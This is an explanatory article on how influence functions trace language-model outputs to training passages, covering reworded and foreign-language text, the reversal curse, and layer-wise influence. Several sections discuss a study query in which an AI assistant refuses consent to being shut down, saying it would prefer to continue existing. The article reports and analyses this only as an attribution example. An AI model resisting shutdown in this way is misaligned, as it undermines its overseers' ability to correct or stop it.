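# How larger language models draw on reworded and foreign-language training text when they recall facts

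## What it means for a training passage to influence a recalled fact

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, so that these probabilities fit an enormous body of text. Nobody enters facts by hand, so if a model continues "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen", something in the training text made that continuation likely. Research on training data attribution tries to identify that text. Developers want to trace a model's error to the page it came from, rights holders want credit and payment, and researchers want to know whether a model copies its sources or generalizes from them.

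A large corpus gives the composition of water over and over, in many wordings and languages, and it also mentions water, hydrogen and oxygen in passages about something else. Four sentences cover the cases that matter:

- **The textbook sentence:** "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen, two very common elements."
- **The formula sentence:** "Every H₂O molecule has two H atoms bonded to one O."
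- **The Korean sentence:** "물은 수소와 산소로 이루어져 있다", which means that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen.
- **The fire-crew sentence:** "The crew sprayed water on the hydrogen and oxygen tanks until the fire went out."

A query is a prompt together with the completion to be explained, here "Water is composed of" and "hydrogen and oxygen". The textbook sentence contains the query word for word. The formula sentence has the same content but shares no words with the query. The Korean sentence is written in a different alphabet. The fire-crew sentence contains most of the query's words but no information about what water is.

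### The counterfactual and the formula

A passage's influence is how much adding it to the training data would change the probability the model assigns to the completion. One could measure this directly by training the model, training it again with one more copy of the textbook sentence, and comparing the two probabilities. But this takes a full training run per passage, which is impractical for millions of passages. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of groups of documents with less computation. They start from a saved intermediate state of a model, edit the documents in the next stretch of training data that match a set of facts, rerun that stretch and see what changed. This works well for testing a hypothesis, but it does not rank ten million passages individually.

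To estimate this influence without retraining the model, researchers use a formula called an influence function. The idea comes from robust statistics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it up to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters. One of the paper's queries was about water.

The derivation starts by giving the extra passage an adjustable weight ε in training. At ε = 0 the passage is absent. At ε = 1/N, where N is the number of training passages, it counts as much as any other. As ε grows, the best setting of the parameters shifts. The influence function takes the slope of that shift at ε = 0, treats the shift as a straight line, and works out what it does to the completion. The result has three factors:

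influence ≈ ∇ log p(completion | prompt)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ log p(passage)

Grosse and colleagues write the last factor as the gradient of a loss, with a minus sign in front. The loss is the negative log-probability, so the two forms agree.

The first factor is the query gradient. It holds one number per parameter, which is how fast the log-probability of "hydrogen and oxygen" would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The last factor is the passage gradient, which is the same measurement for the training passage and gives the direction in which training on that passage pushes the parameters. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the passage also makes the completion more likely.

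The middle factor, H⁻¹, corrects for everything else the model has learned. It is the inverse of the Hessian, H, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Even a small move in a sharply curved direction worsens the predictions on a lot of other text, so training would move the parameters only a little that way, but they can move far in a flat direction with almost no increase in the loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for this by shrinking movement in sharply curved directions and enlarging it in flat ones.

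Dividing by curvature can reverse the ranking of two passages, as an invented model with two parameters shows. Suppose the query gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the first passage's gradient is (0.2, 0.2), and the second's is (0, 0.3). Multiplying each passage's gradient by the query gradient, parameter by parameter, and adding the products gives the first passage a score of 0.08 and the second 0.03. If the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, dividing each product by its parameter's curvature before adding changes the scores to 0.046 and 0.06, so the second passage ranks higher.

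### Why the inverse Hessian needs approximating

The first problem is the size of the Hessian, which has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and inverting the matrix adds further difficulty.

More computing power would not solve the second problem. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the Hessian need not be positive definite away from a minimum of the loss. Developers stop training large models well before they reach such a minimum. The loss can therefore curve downward in some directions or not curve at all, and dividing by negative or zero curvature gives meaningless results. The usual fix is to substitute the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a closely related matrix that never has negative curvature, and to add a small constant to the curvature in every direction so that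 it is never zero.

With the repair, the formula approximates what happens if the finished model learns the passage while a penalty keeps it close to its current state, rather than what happens if a model is trained from scratch with one more passage. The two results can differ, especially if the passage mattered early in training.

Even the substitute is far too big to invert. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes two broad ways around this. One is an iterative solver, which must be run again for every query. Grosse and colleagues say it often needs thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. They chose the other, a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent and builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table has a trillion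 entries, one for each pair of weights, while the two smaller tables have a million entries each.

The middle factor is a crude correction for curvature, but leaving it out and simply multiplying the gradients gives worse results. When Grosse and colleagues tried this on their smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top passages had no noticeable relationship to the query. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared three versions of the formula on small models and found that the one without any curvature correction was consistently the weakest.

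Computing passage gradients for an entire corpus takes about as much computation as training the model did, so for most of their experiments Grosse and colleagues scanned only a fraction of the corpus, at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The rest of the corpus may contain passages more influential than the ones they found.

### How to read the scores

Grosse and colleagues measure influence as a change in the completion's log-probability, so an influence of 1 means that one added copy of the passage multiplies the completion's probability by e, about 2.718. An influence of 0.1 corresponds to a factor of about 1.105, and 0.01 to a factor of about 1.01.

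Most scores are small. For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted on the 52-billion-parameter model, values above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The top passage they show for the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index" scored 0.055. Smaller models can give much larger scores, and a passage with a large score may still be irrelevant. On the 810-million-parameter model, a passage about German politics scored 9.924 for a word problem about a babysitter's pay. That score would imply that one more copy of the passage makes the answer about 20,000 times as likely, so it is safer not to take it literally.

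If each passage has only a small influence on a recalled fact, the fact comes from many passages together. Suppose training raised the probability of "hydrogen and oxygen" from one in a thousand to nine in ten, a gain of 6.8 in log-probability. Under the straight-line approximation contributions add up, so that gain would take 68 passages with an influence of 0.1 each, or 680 passages at 0.01. Grosse and colleagues also concluded from their own scores that the completions they examined came from the collective contributions of many training examples.

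A low influence score can mean that a passage taught the model nothing, or that hundreds of other passages had already taught it the same thing. If a completion already has a probability of 0.9, its log-probability can rise by only 0.105, whatever anyone adds to the training data. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, suspect a similar effect for very common facts, which models learn early and which then leave only faint gradients at the end of training. The opening line of *Anna Karenina* may be another case. Grosse and colleagues found a passage that quotes it exactly, but the passage's influence on the completion of that line was only 0.009.

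Influence is also spread unevenly across the many passages. The top scores roughly follow a power law, and for the water query the tail is heavy enough that the fitted distribution has infinite variance. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences held between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, states that a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence, which is a generous reading of those figures.

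### Sharing words, stating the fact, influencing the model

A passage can relate to a query in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can share words with the query (lexical overlap), state or logically imply the fact (which makes it an entailing passage), or influence the model. You can check the first two by reading, but influence also depends on the model, so the same sentence can strongly influence one model and have no influence on another.

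The fire-crew sentence is an example of overlap without entailment. Nadkarni and colleagues give an everyday example, a document that mentions both Paris and France but not which city is the capital. The formula sentence shows entailment without overlap, at least for a reader who knows the chemical symbols, as does the Korean sentence for a reader of Korean.

Passages often influence a recalled fact without entailing it. Training on the fire-crew sentence makes the phrase "hydrogen and oxygen" more likely in a context that mentions water, which may be enough to help the model answer the query. To look for such influence, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia minus the sentences that supported certain facts, and kept the facts that only the first model had learned. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, about 66 percent named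 just one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19 percent named both.

Some of that is an artifact of the method, which rescales every gradient to the same length. The researchers think this inflates the measured influence of very short sentences, such as a bare place and date. The models were also small. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues found that close to 40 percent of the top passages entailed the fact when it was moderately common, though most still did not. For example, when their model completed a prompt about the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin with "Germany", the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

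A passage can also entail a fact but have little or no influence on the model's recall of it. The Korean sentence states the fact, but a model that has built no connection between Korean and English would gain nothing from it on the English query. Chang and colleagues measured the milder case, where the influence is small. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, which they call the tail-patch score. Sentences known to state the fact scored +0.52% on average. The sentences that their influence method ranked highest scored +0.90%, even though many of them did not state the fact. Sentences chosen by BM25, a standard formula for word-matching search, scored +0.41%.

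Overlap does not guarantee influence either. The fire-crew sentence might have no influence on this query if the model has already learned to tell a list of tanks from a statement about chemistry. A passage can also be influential without having either of the other two properties. In one query from Grosse and colleagues, an AI assistant objects to being shut down. The most influential passages for the largest model included a story about a man dying of thirst in the desert, face to face with a snake.

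According to *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, word matching often beat influence-style methods in earlier fact-tracing tests because the queries and passages shared words. If every passage that states the fact also repeats the query's words, the test can't show whether a method is finding passages that caused the model's answer or only passages with matching words.

### Paraphrastic and cross-lingual influence

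Paraphrastic influence comes from a passage that expresses the same content in the same language but shares few words with the query. The formula sentence has this kind of influence if it raises the probability of "hydrogen and oxygen". Cross-lingual influence comes from a passage in a different language from the query, as when the Korean sentence raises the probability of the same answer to the English prompt.

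The formula shows why neither is guaranteed. The textbook sentence trains the model on the exact continuation that the query tests, so the two gradients are bound to have a lot in common. The Korean sentence trains the model to produce 수소 and 산소, and doesn't contain the word "hydrogen". It can help with the English completion only through parameters that the model uses for both languages, and if there are no such parameters, the product of the gradients is close to zero. The same problem applies less strongly to the sentence with the chemical formula, which trains the model to produce "H" and "O".

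Paraphrastic influence requires the same content, but cross-lingual influence requires only a different language. A Korean story about a fire crew and some tanks could therefore have cross-lingual influence on the water query, even though no fact would have transferred from Korean to English. Text in different languages can also overlap, since Korean chemistry texts also write H₂O.

A correct answer in a second language can have causes other than cross-lingual influence. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, describe three ways a model trained first on English and then on Persian might give a fact correctly in Persian. It may have carried the fact over from English text, learned it again from Persian text, or guessed from shallow cues, for instance by pairing a Persian name with an Iranian city. To isolate the first case,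 they remove the fact from the Persian training data and make the wrong answers hard to rule out from shallow cues.

Influence across languages also doesn't guarantee cross-lingual transfer, which is the ability to recall in one language a fact learned from text in another. A passage can make the right answer more likely, but not enough for the model to recall the fact. For example, a Korean passage with an influence of 0.1 makes the right English completion about a tenth more likely. If a wrong completion started out ten times as likely as the right one, the model still gets the answer wrong.

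## Influence from passages that say the same thing in other words

The claim that larger models draw more on reworded text goes back to a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues. The most influential passages they found for a small model mostly share words with the query, while those for a large model tend to share its theme. The pattern is fairly clear for role-play and word problems but much weaker for facts. When a model recalls a fact, a passage that names the answer before the subject has hardly any influence beyond that of the answer's own words, and this does not seem to change as models get larger.

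### Four models and ten million passages

Grosse and colleagues compared four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. Pretrained models have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to act as chat assistants. Many of the queries nevertheless came from conversations with an assistant, which ran on a larger model than any of the four. Seven other queries are simple factual statements split into a prompt and its completion. Besides the water query, they include "The first President of the United States was", completed by "George Washington", and "The Ring was brought to Mount Doom by", completed by "Frodo Baggins".

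For most experiments, the researchers drew their 10 million or more passages from the pretraining text without a filter. Filtering by shared words first would have taken far less computation, but it would have removed the passages that matter most here, those that influence the model without sharing words with the query. To make the full scan feasible, they computed each passage's gradient once and compared it with dozens of queries at the same time.

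Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores only for each transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position in the text separately. These layers hold most of the parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them. The scores omit any influence that runs through the word embeddings or through the attention layers, which carry information from one position to another.

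The researchers noticed that passages often looked irrelevant when their scores came almost entirely from a few tokens. They marked these passages as probably spurious and usually show the top unmarked passage instead. They don't know whether the marked passages are errors of the method or real influence, and this uncertainty matters for the factual queries.

### From shared words to shared themes

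In the shutdown query, someone tells an AI assistant that its experiment is over and asks for its consent to being switched off. The assistant refuses, saying it "would prefer to continue existing and learning". For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 passages all share short strings of tokens with this exchange but have little or nothing to do with its meaning. One describes Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had got used to "existing under their own authority". Another argues that an Israeli government without a majority has "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage is a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, counts down to ignition and asks why the crew can't stay.

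The math_clips query is a word problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the completion calculates the total, 72. The smallest model's top five passages repeat tokens such as "add". The sixth, from a lawsuit over an elevator accident, discusses whether the clips that held the elevator car count as safety devices. For the largest model, the top passage is a worked trigonometry problem, and the second adds up the friends of four girls to explain why people's friends tend to have more friends than they do.

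Grosse and colleagues chose these examples, but they also give some counts. In one query, the assistant jokingly describes Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. All of the smallest model's top 50 passages contain keywords from the joke, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's top 50 contain political satire, fake news and parodies.

The change is not always steady. Crowdworkers read the top six passages for seven of the queries, one of which asks where a bullet goes if there is no gravity or air resistance. The smallest model's six passages are nearly all about bullets or motion, and one contains the question word for word. The 6.4-billion-parameter model is eight times as large, but its six passages include a history of Bitcoin and two descriptions of rowing machines. For the 52-billion-parameter model, five of the six are again about physics or bullets.

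Few independent studies have tested the trend. Sindlinger and colleagues report that larger models surfaced more related examples for some grammatical structures, such as reflexive pronouns, but all their models were small. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, checked its influence scores by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. The study is unusually careful, but it can't test a claim about scale because all its models had 67 million parameters.

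### Facts change less with scale

For simple factual queries such as the one about inflation, Grosse and colleagues found that the 100 most influential passages often contained the information needed to complete the statement, for models of every size. Even the 810-million-parameter model drew on a passage with the sentence "The most common measure of inflation is the Consumer Price Index". Larger models had less room to improve here than on the shutdown query, where the small model's passages were irrelevant.

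The largest model's top passages for these facts also stay close to the query's wording. The one for inflation contains "Inflation is most commonly measured using the Consumer Price Index", which is closer to the query than the small model's sentence. The one for water is about hydrogen cars and contains the query word for word.

The crowdworkers' notes on the top six passages suggest a larger change. For inflation, all six of the 52-billion-parameter model's passages mention the Consumer Price Index, compared with one of the smallest model's and none of the 6.4-billion-parameter model's. The latter include NASA reports on how lava flows inflate. However, all six of the smallest model's passages score higher than the one the paper presents as its top result, so the filter for spurious passages had probably marked them all. Whether scale helped on this query depends on whether those six passages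 are really spurious, which nobody has established.

The notes show no improvement from the smallest model to the largest for the fact about the first president. Two of the smallest model's six passages identify Washington as the first president, as do two of the largest model's. The largest model's top passage is about the television series *Doctor Who*.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used influence functions and found that models rely more on individual documents when they answer factual questions than when they answer reasoning questions. Influence also varied more from document to document for factual questions, especially in a 35-billion-parameter model. Many documents had a similar influence on different reasoning questions of the same type, which suggests that they taught a procedure. A worked example can help with other problems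 that use the same procedure, but a passage on economics is little help in recalling the name of an index unless it includes that name.

A passage can also share a query's theme without paraphrasing it. A paraphrase of the shutdown query would describe another AI refusing to be switched off, in different words. The scene with Hal and the trigonometry problem differ in content from their queries, so neither shows paraphrastic influence. The closest case in the natural text is code. One query is a binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list, written in Python with single letters as variable names. The largest model's third-ranked passage, after the filter, is a binary search in Java with names such as "left" and "right". The procedure is the same and the tokens mostly differ, but the example is an algorithm rather than a fact, and the researchers chose it because it was interesting.

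### Two invented facts

Two natural passages differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Grosse and colleagues therefore wrote their own passages, since an influence function works just as well for a sentence that no model has seen.

The researchers used two invented facts, which the models could not already know. One was that Zorald Pfaff was the first president of the republic of Astrobia, and the other was that the substance gleem is made of hydrogenium and oxium. Each query ended with the answer, either the name or the two substances, as the completion. The researchers then varied the training sentence and measured its influence on the unchanged query. The pattern was the same for both invented facts and similar for real ones.

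| Training sentence | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the same meaning and the answer after the subject | Stays high |
| Answer removed | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Lower |
| Unrelated sentence | Near zero |
| Answer before the subject | Much lower |
| Answer first, and the rest of the fact removed | About the same as with the answer first and the fact complete |

The first row is the best evidence from influence functions that a reworded statement of a fact can affect a model's recall of that fact. In the third row, changing the meaning lowers the influence score, so the score probably doesn't come from shared words alone.

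But the researchers reworded only the relation, not the answer, so every sentence that kept its influence also kept the exact string "Zorald Pfaff" or "hydrogenium and oxium". None of them expresses the answer itself in other symbols, as the formula sentence about H₂O does. This hardly matters when the answer is a person's name, because names have few paraphrases, but it matters a lot for a substance, a date or a definition.

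In the last two rows, the answer comes first. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" states the fact as plainly as the original, but it had no more influence than a sentence that contained the name but not the presidency. Training on it makes the string "Zorald Pfaff" a little more likely in general, and the relation between the name and the office adds no measurable influence.

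### Why the answer has to come last

The same thing happened in natural text. For the query about the first president, the most influential passages consistently put a phrase like "first President of the United States" before "George Washington". For a query that translates English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 passages also gave the English first. The researchers report that swapping the two languages within these passages cut their influence to a tenth or less. The drop was smaller in the example they print, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone already scored 0.020.

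Part of the reason lies in how these models learn. They read from left to right, and training rewards them for predicting each token from the ones before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes the probability of a text as a product of such predictions:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

A sentence that ends in "Zorald Pfaff" trains the model to predict the name from a description of the office, which is also what the model must do to answer the query. A sentence that begins with the name trains the model to predict the office from the name, and the model predicts the name only at the start, before it has read anything about Astrobia.

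Even so, a model could in principle store the fact in one place and use it in both directions. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the way a transformer divides work between its layers makes this difficult. A transformer processes the words it has read from the bottom layer upward, in increasingly abstract form, and uses its top layers to work out exactly which token comes next. The lower layers therefore represent Washington when the model reads "George Washington was the first President", while the top layers produce his name when the model has to write it. The layers don't share parameters, so an update to what the lower layers store about Washington does not directly change what the top layers can produce.

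They offer this as a hypothesis and add that influence functions describe only small changes around the finished model. Over a full training run, a model might still learn to generalize across word orders in ways that influence functions can't capture, and only training experiments can check whether it does.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, ran such experiments at about the same time. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models, which means that they continued training the existing models on new text. The text described invented celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always put the name first and another set of 30 always put the description first, with 30 wordings of each fact. A third set appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts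 are reversible. The test questions used wordings that the researchers had kept out of training. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The same-order results are direct evidence, without relying on an influence formula, that a model can recall a fact under a new wording. But they don't isolate the effect of a single reworded passage, because the model had seen 30 versions of each fact. The 96.7 percent also comes from questions whose answer was a name the model had seen verbatim. When it had to produce a description, it was right half the time, partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name.

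Berglund and colleagues found no sign of learning in the reversed order. They tested whether the description at least made the right name more likely than a random name from the same training data, and found no significant difference in any of 12 runs, which covered four model sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. This fits the Astrobia result well. Every name in the comparison had appeared in training, so each had received whatever boost comes from the string alone, and the right name showed no further boost.

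Neither the 30 wordings nor larger models helped. Yet models easily reverse such a statement when it appears in the prompt, so they understand the logic but lack access to the stored fact.

The two studies' agreement is more convincing because they have different weaknesses. Berglund and colleagues observed the effects of actual training, but they did so by training a finished model on a small set of invented facts. The influence scores cover realistic pretraining but depend on a series of approximations.

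The evidence from real facts is looser. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data, so this result is only suggestive. More data alone may not fix this difficulty with recalling facts in reverse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the pattern by which most things in a corpus are rare. A rare fact may well appear in only one order. Also training on reversed text, with names left intact, helped considerably.

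Other researchers changed the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0 percent for Llama, which learns by predicting text from left to right. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied what causes this difference. They hid parts of each training sentence and trained models to fill them in. One model trained this way answered 86.4 percent of reversed questions about the invented celebrities correctly. When the researchers never hid the name, so that the model never had to predict it, accuracy fell to zero.

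Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the internal representations of the models that had succeeded. A fact's representation was about as far from that of its own reversal as from those of other facts, and a simple classifier could not reliably identify true reversals. They conclude that the models had probably stored two separate entries rather than one fact that works in both directions, although they can't rule out a more complicated link. If so, a model that answers in both orders has learned the fact twice, because training made it predict both ends, and has not learned to draw on one passage for both questions.

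This supports the idea that models store what they read separately from what they produce, but the separation can't depend entirely on different layers, because theorists have derived the reversal curse in a simplified one-layer model. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that extra regularizing examples in the training data let even a one-layer transformer learn to reverse facts. So left-to-right models can overcome the reversal curse, but apparently not from ordinary statements of the fact alone.

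### Which layers facts draw on

Grosse and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributes to a passage's influence. Their approximation treats the layers as independent, so a passage's score is a sum with one term per layer. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they averaged these terms over 25,000 passages and found that influence was spread almost evenly across the layers.

Individual queries differed considerably from the average. For simple factual completions, such as the water and inflation queries, influence was concentrated in the upper layers, as it was for memorized quotations. For mathematics, code and translation, it was concentrated in the middle layers. For role-play, it was mostly in the middle layers, with some at both ends of the network. The pattern was roughly the same in the smallest model, but less consistent.

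To see what the layers respond to, the researchers took the 10,000 most influential passages for the inflation query and ranked them again, using only the upper, middle or lower third of the network:

- **Upper third:** the top passage explains retail inflation in India and its link to the Consumer Price Index.
- **Middle third:** the top passage runs through economic indicators such as the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence, and never mentions the Consumer Price Index.
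- **Lower third:** the top passage reports American Consumer Price Index figures for July 2018.

Anthropic reports that, in general, the bottom and top layers respond to detailed wording and the middle layers respond to themes. Even so, searching for paraphrases with the middle layers alone can miss the fact. In the inflation example, the middle-layer passage contains nothing about how inflation is measured.

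The upper-layer result is a reason to expect a passage that words the answer differently to have only weak influence. If recall of a simple fact depends mostly on the layers that choose specific tokens, then a passage helps mostly by training the model to produce those tokens, which the formula sentence doesn't do. Grosse and colleagues read the inflation example as agreeing with earlier research that places factual knowledge in the middle layers. This seems to conflict with their finding that simple factual completions draw on the upper layers. Both could be true if the middle layers hold general knowledge about the economy and the upper layers turn it into the name of the index, but the paper does not test this.

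### Can a paraphrase lead back to its original?

*Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, January 2026) provides a more direct test. It argues that training on a paraphrase should change a model in much the same way as training on the original, so the gradients of the two should point in similar directions. If a method can't match a paraphrase to its original by comparing gradients, there is little reason to trust its rankings of influence.

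The researchers used a version of OLMo, an open model with 1.2 billion parameters, and 988 pairs of instructions and responses from its fine-tuning data. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased both parts of each pair, changing "Can brain cells move?" to "Are brain cells capable of moving?", for example. The researchers then compared each paraphrase's gradient with those of five candidates: the original pair and the four training examples that shared the most words with the paraphrase. They compared only the directions of the gradients, without the correction for curvature that an influence function applies. A random guess would pick the original 20 percent of the time.

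The paraphrase's gradient was closest to the original's in 99.3 percent of cases. Most of the failures occurred when the original was an instruction to translate a German sentence and GPT-4o-mini translated the sentence instead of rewording the instruction.

In a second version, the researchers kept the paraphrased instruction but had OLMo write its own response. Using the gradient, they identified the original in only 21.8 percent of cases. With 988 trials, chance alone could easily produce a result that far above 20 percent.

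The first result is less impressive than it looks. The typical response is several hundred tokens long, and a paraphrase of a long answer about brain cells still contains the words "brain" and "cells" many times. The other candidates were the nearest matches among fewer than a thousand examples, so they were often about something else. The gradients may have matched on topic and on the words the paraphrase kept. The test also did not involve single facts, where the two texts might have only one sentence in common.

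The second result has two possible explanations. OLMo's own response can differ from the original in content as well as wording, so the original may not have shaped it. Alternatively, the original did shape the response, but the comparison of gradients did not detect this. Hinterleitner and colleagues got better results with only about 36 percent of the network's components, but they had selected those components for their accuracy on this same task.

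In the second version, the middle layers did worst and the first and last layers did best. We would expect the opposite if the middle layers captured meaning independently of wording. This is weak evidence against the 2023 findings on layers, because the model was small, there was no curvature correction, and the accuracies were close to chance. The drop from 99.3 to 21.8 percent is harder to dismiss, because anyone who traces a fact has to start from a sentence the model wrote itself, as in the second version.

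## Influence from passages in another language

A translation is an extreme form of paraphrase, since it can have the same meaning as the query without sharing a word with it. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues found that English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish queries in their smallest model, and that this influence grew with model size. Later research on how models represent several languages mostly supports the trend. But the test included only one fact, and it measured only the influence of English text on queries in other languages, not the influence of Korean or Turkish text on English answers.

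### The Korean and Turkish test

The researchers reused two of their English queries, the water query and the shutdown query. For each of the four models, they took the ten English passages that most influenced each query. They then translated the queries by hand into Korean and Turkish and computed how much the same passages, still in English, influenced the translated queries.

A passage that helps only because it repeats the query's words should lose its influence when the query is translated. This happened in the 810-million-parameter model, where the passages had negligible influence on the translated queries. Anthropic reports that the influence increased gradually in the larger models, getting "considerably stronger with model size".

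Neither publication gives numbers for influence across languages. The results appear as rows of ten shaded cells, one row per language. The Korean and Turkish rows become more visible from model to model, but readers can't tell from the shading whether an English passage keeps a tenth of its influence or half of it.

Each model also had its own ten passages, which makes the shutdown result hard to interpret. The smallest model's top passages for that query, such as the one about Anglican churches, contain nothing that could help a model write the Korean version, however well it connected the two languages. The lack of influence may be due to the passages rather than the model. Scoring the largest model's ten passages on all four models would have distinguished between these explanations.

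This problem affects the water query less, because the top passages for simple facts often contained the relevant information at every model size. The water query is therefore the better evidence of the two, and the only evidence about facts.

### What the test leaves out

Even the water result doesn't show that the model recalled in Korean a fact it had learned in English. Training on the largest model's top passage, which is about hydrogen cars, could teach the model something about water that it can use in Korean, or it could just make the Korean words for hydrogen and oxygen more likely in any sentence about chemistry. The researchers separated these possibilities in their tests with the invented republic of Astrobia, but they didn't repeat those tests across languages.

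The researchers also chose the ten passages for their influence on the English query. Hundreds of Korean passages might have influenced the Korean query more than any of these ten did. The test therefore shows that English text can affect a Korean completion, but not that it matters much compared with Korean text.

Tracing an English answer to a foreign-language source requires the opposite test, which would start from an English query and search for influential Korean or Turkish passages. The formula helps a little because it is symmetric. If an English passage raises the log-probability of a Korean completion by some amount, training on that completion raises the log-probability of the whole English passage by the same amount. But the passage is 512 tokens long and the increase could fall anywhere in it, so the result doesn't show whether the few tokens that name the answer became more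 likely.

### Comparing models of different sizes

A passage's score on the Korean query in the small model can't be meaningfully compared with a score from the large one, because scores tend to fall as models grow, even within English. For the inflation query, the top passage scored 0.122 on the smallest model and 0.055 on the largest. For a query in which the assistant turns down a bargain between being helpful and being harmless, the top score fell from 0.681 to 0.126.

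Part of the difference comes from the correction for curvature. The researchers add a constant to the curvature equal to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, so the constant changes from model to model. If one model had half the curvature of another in every direction and the same gradients, all its scores would be twice as high. A larger model may also have learned more already, which leaves less for another passage to add.

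A better measure is the passage's score on the Korean query divided by its score on the English query, within the same model:

ratio = (q_Koreanᵀ · H⁻¹ · t) / (q_Englishᵀ · H⁻¹ · t)

Here t is the passage gradient, and the two q's are the query gradients. Both scores use the same passage and the same inverse Hessian, so a change that doubles every score in the model leaves the ratio alone. Some invented numbers show why this matters:

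| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the English query | 0.400 | 0.050 |
| Score on the Korean query | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Ratio | 1% | 20% |

The Korean score rises by a factor of 2.5, but the share of the passage's influence that remains after translation rises by a factor of 20. That share could rise even if the Korean score fell.

Grosse and colleagues don't report the ratio of the passages' influence on the translations to their influence on the English query, but the shading supports an increase with model size. The researchers chose the passages because they have substantial influence on the English query in the smallest model, where they have almost none on the translations. The ratio must therefore start near zero, and it is clearly above zero in the larger models.

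The ratio depends on more than how much information crosses between the languages. If a model already gives the English answer with near certainty but is still unsure in Korean, the English score shrinks and the ratio goes up. Longer completions can also score higher, because the score covers every token. The Turkish shutdown completion repeats almost the same sentence, so even a perfectly multilingual model might not give it the same score as the English one. Picking passages for their high English scores pushes the ratio down, because it favors passages whose English scores are too high by chance.

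### Bilingual pages and translations

Some web pages contain the same text in two languages, and these could connect the languages directly. In the English-to-Mandarin query from Grosse and colleagues, the prompt is a short English text about playing frisbee with a dog, and the completion is the same text in Mandarin. One of the most influential passages for the largest model alternates English lines about an entertainer's career with their Mandarin translations. The passage has nothing to do with dogs, so it probably helps by showing the model how to translate.

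This passage's score fell from 0.116 to 0.030 when the researchers put the Mandarin first. The Mandarin alone scored 0.020, so the English lines added 0.096 when they came first and 0.010 when they came second. They therefore added almost ten times as much when the passage's order matched the query's.

A page that gives the sentence about water in Korean and then in English may therefore do little to connect an English prompt to a Korean answer. A model could still learn the fact in either language from the page, since each half is an ordinary sentence. However, the test used a translation query, and nobody has repeated it with a factual one.

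A translation can also appear without the original next to it. Suppose a Korean website publishes a translated English chemistry article, and a model learns the composition of water from it. Because a translator had already put the fact into Korean before training began, the Korean page would influence the model's answer in Korean even if the model had no connection between the two languages. The English original might have no influence.

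*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests how much models need bilingual documents by pretraining them from scratch with different kinds of these documents removed. Bilingual documents made up less than 2 percent of the data, but translation depended heavily on them, especially on those with parallel translations. Other tasks that required understanding or reasoning across languages were largely unaffected by their removal.

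### Borrowing across languages during fine-tuning

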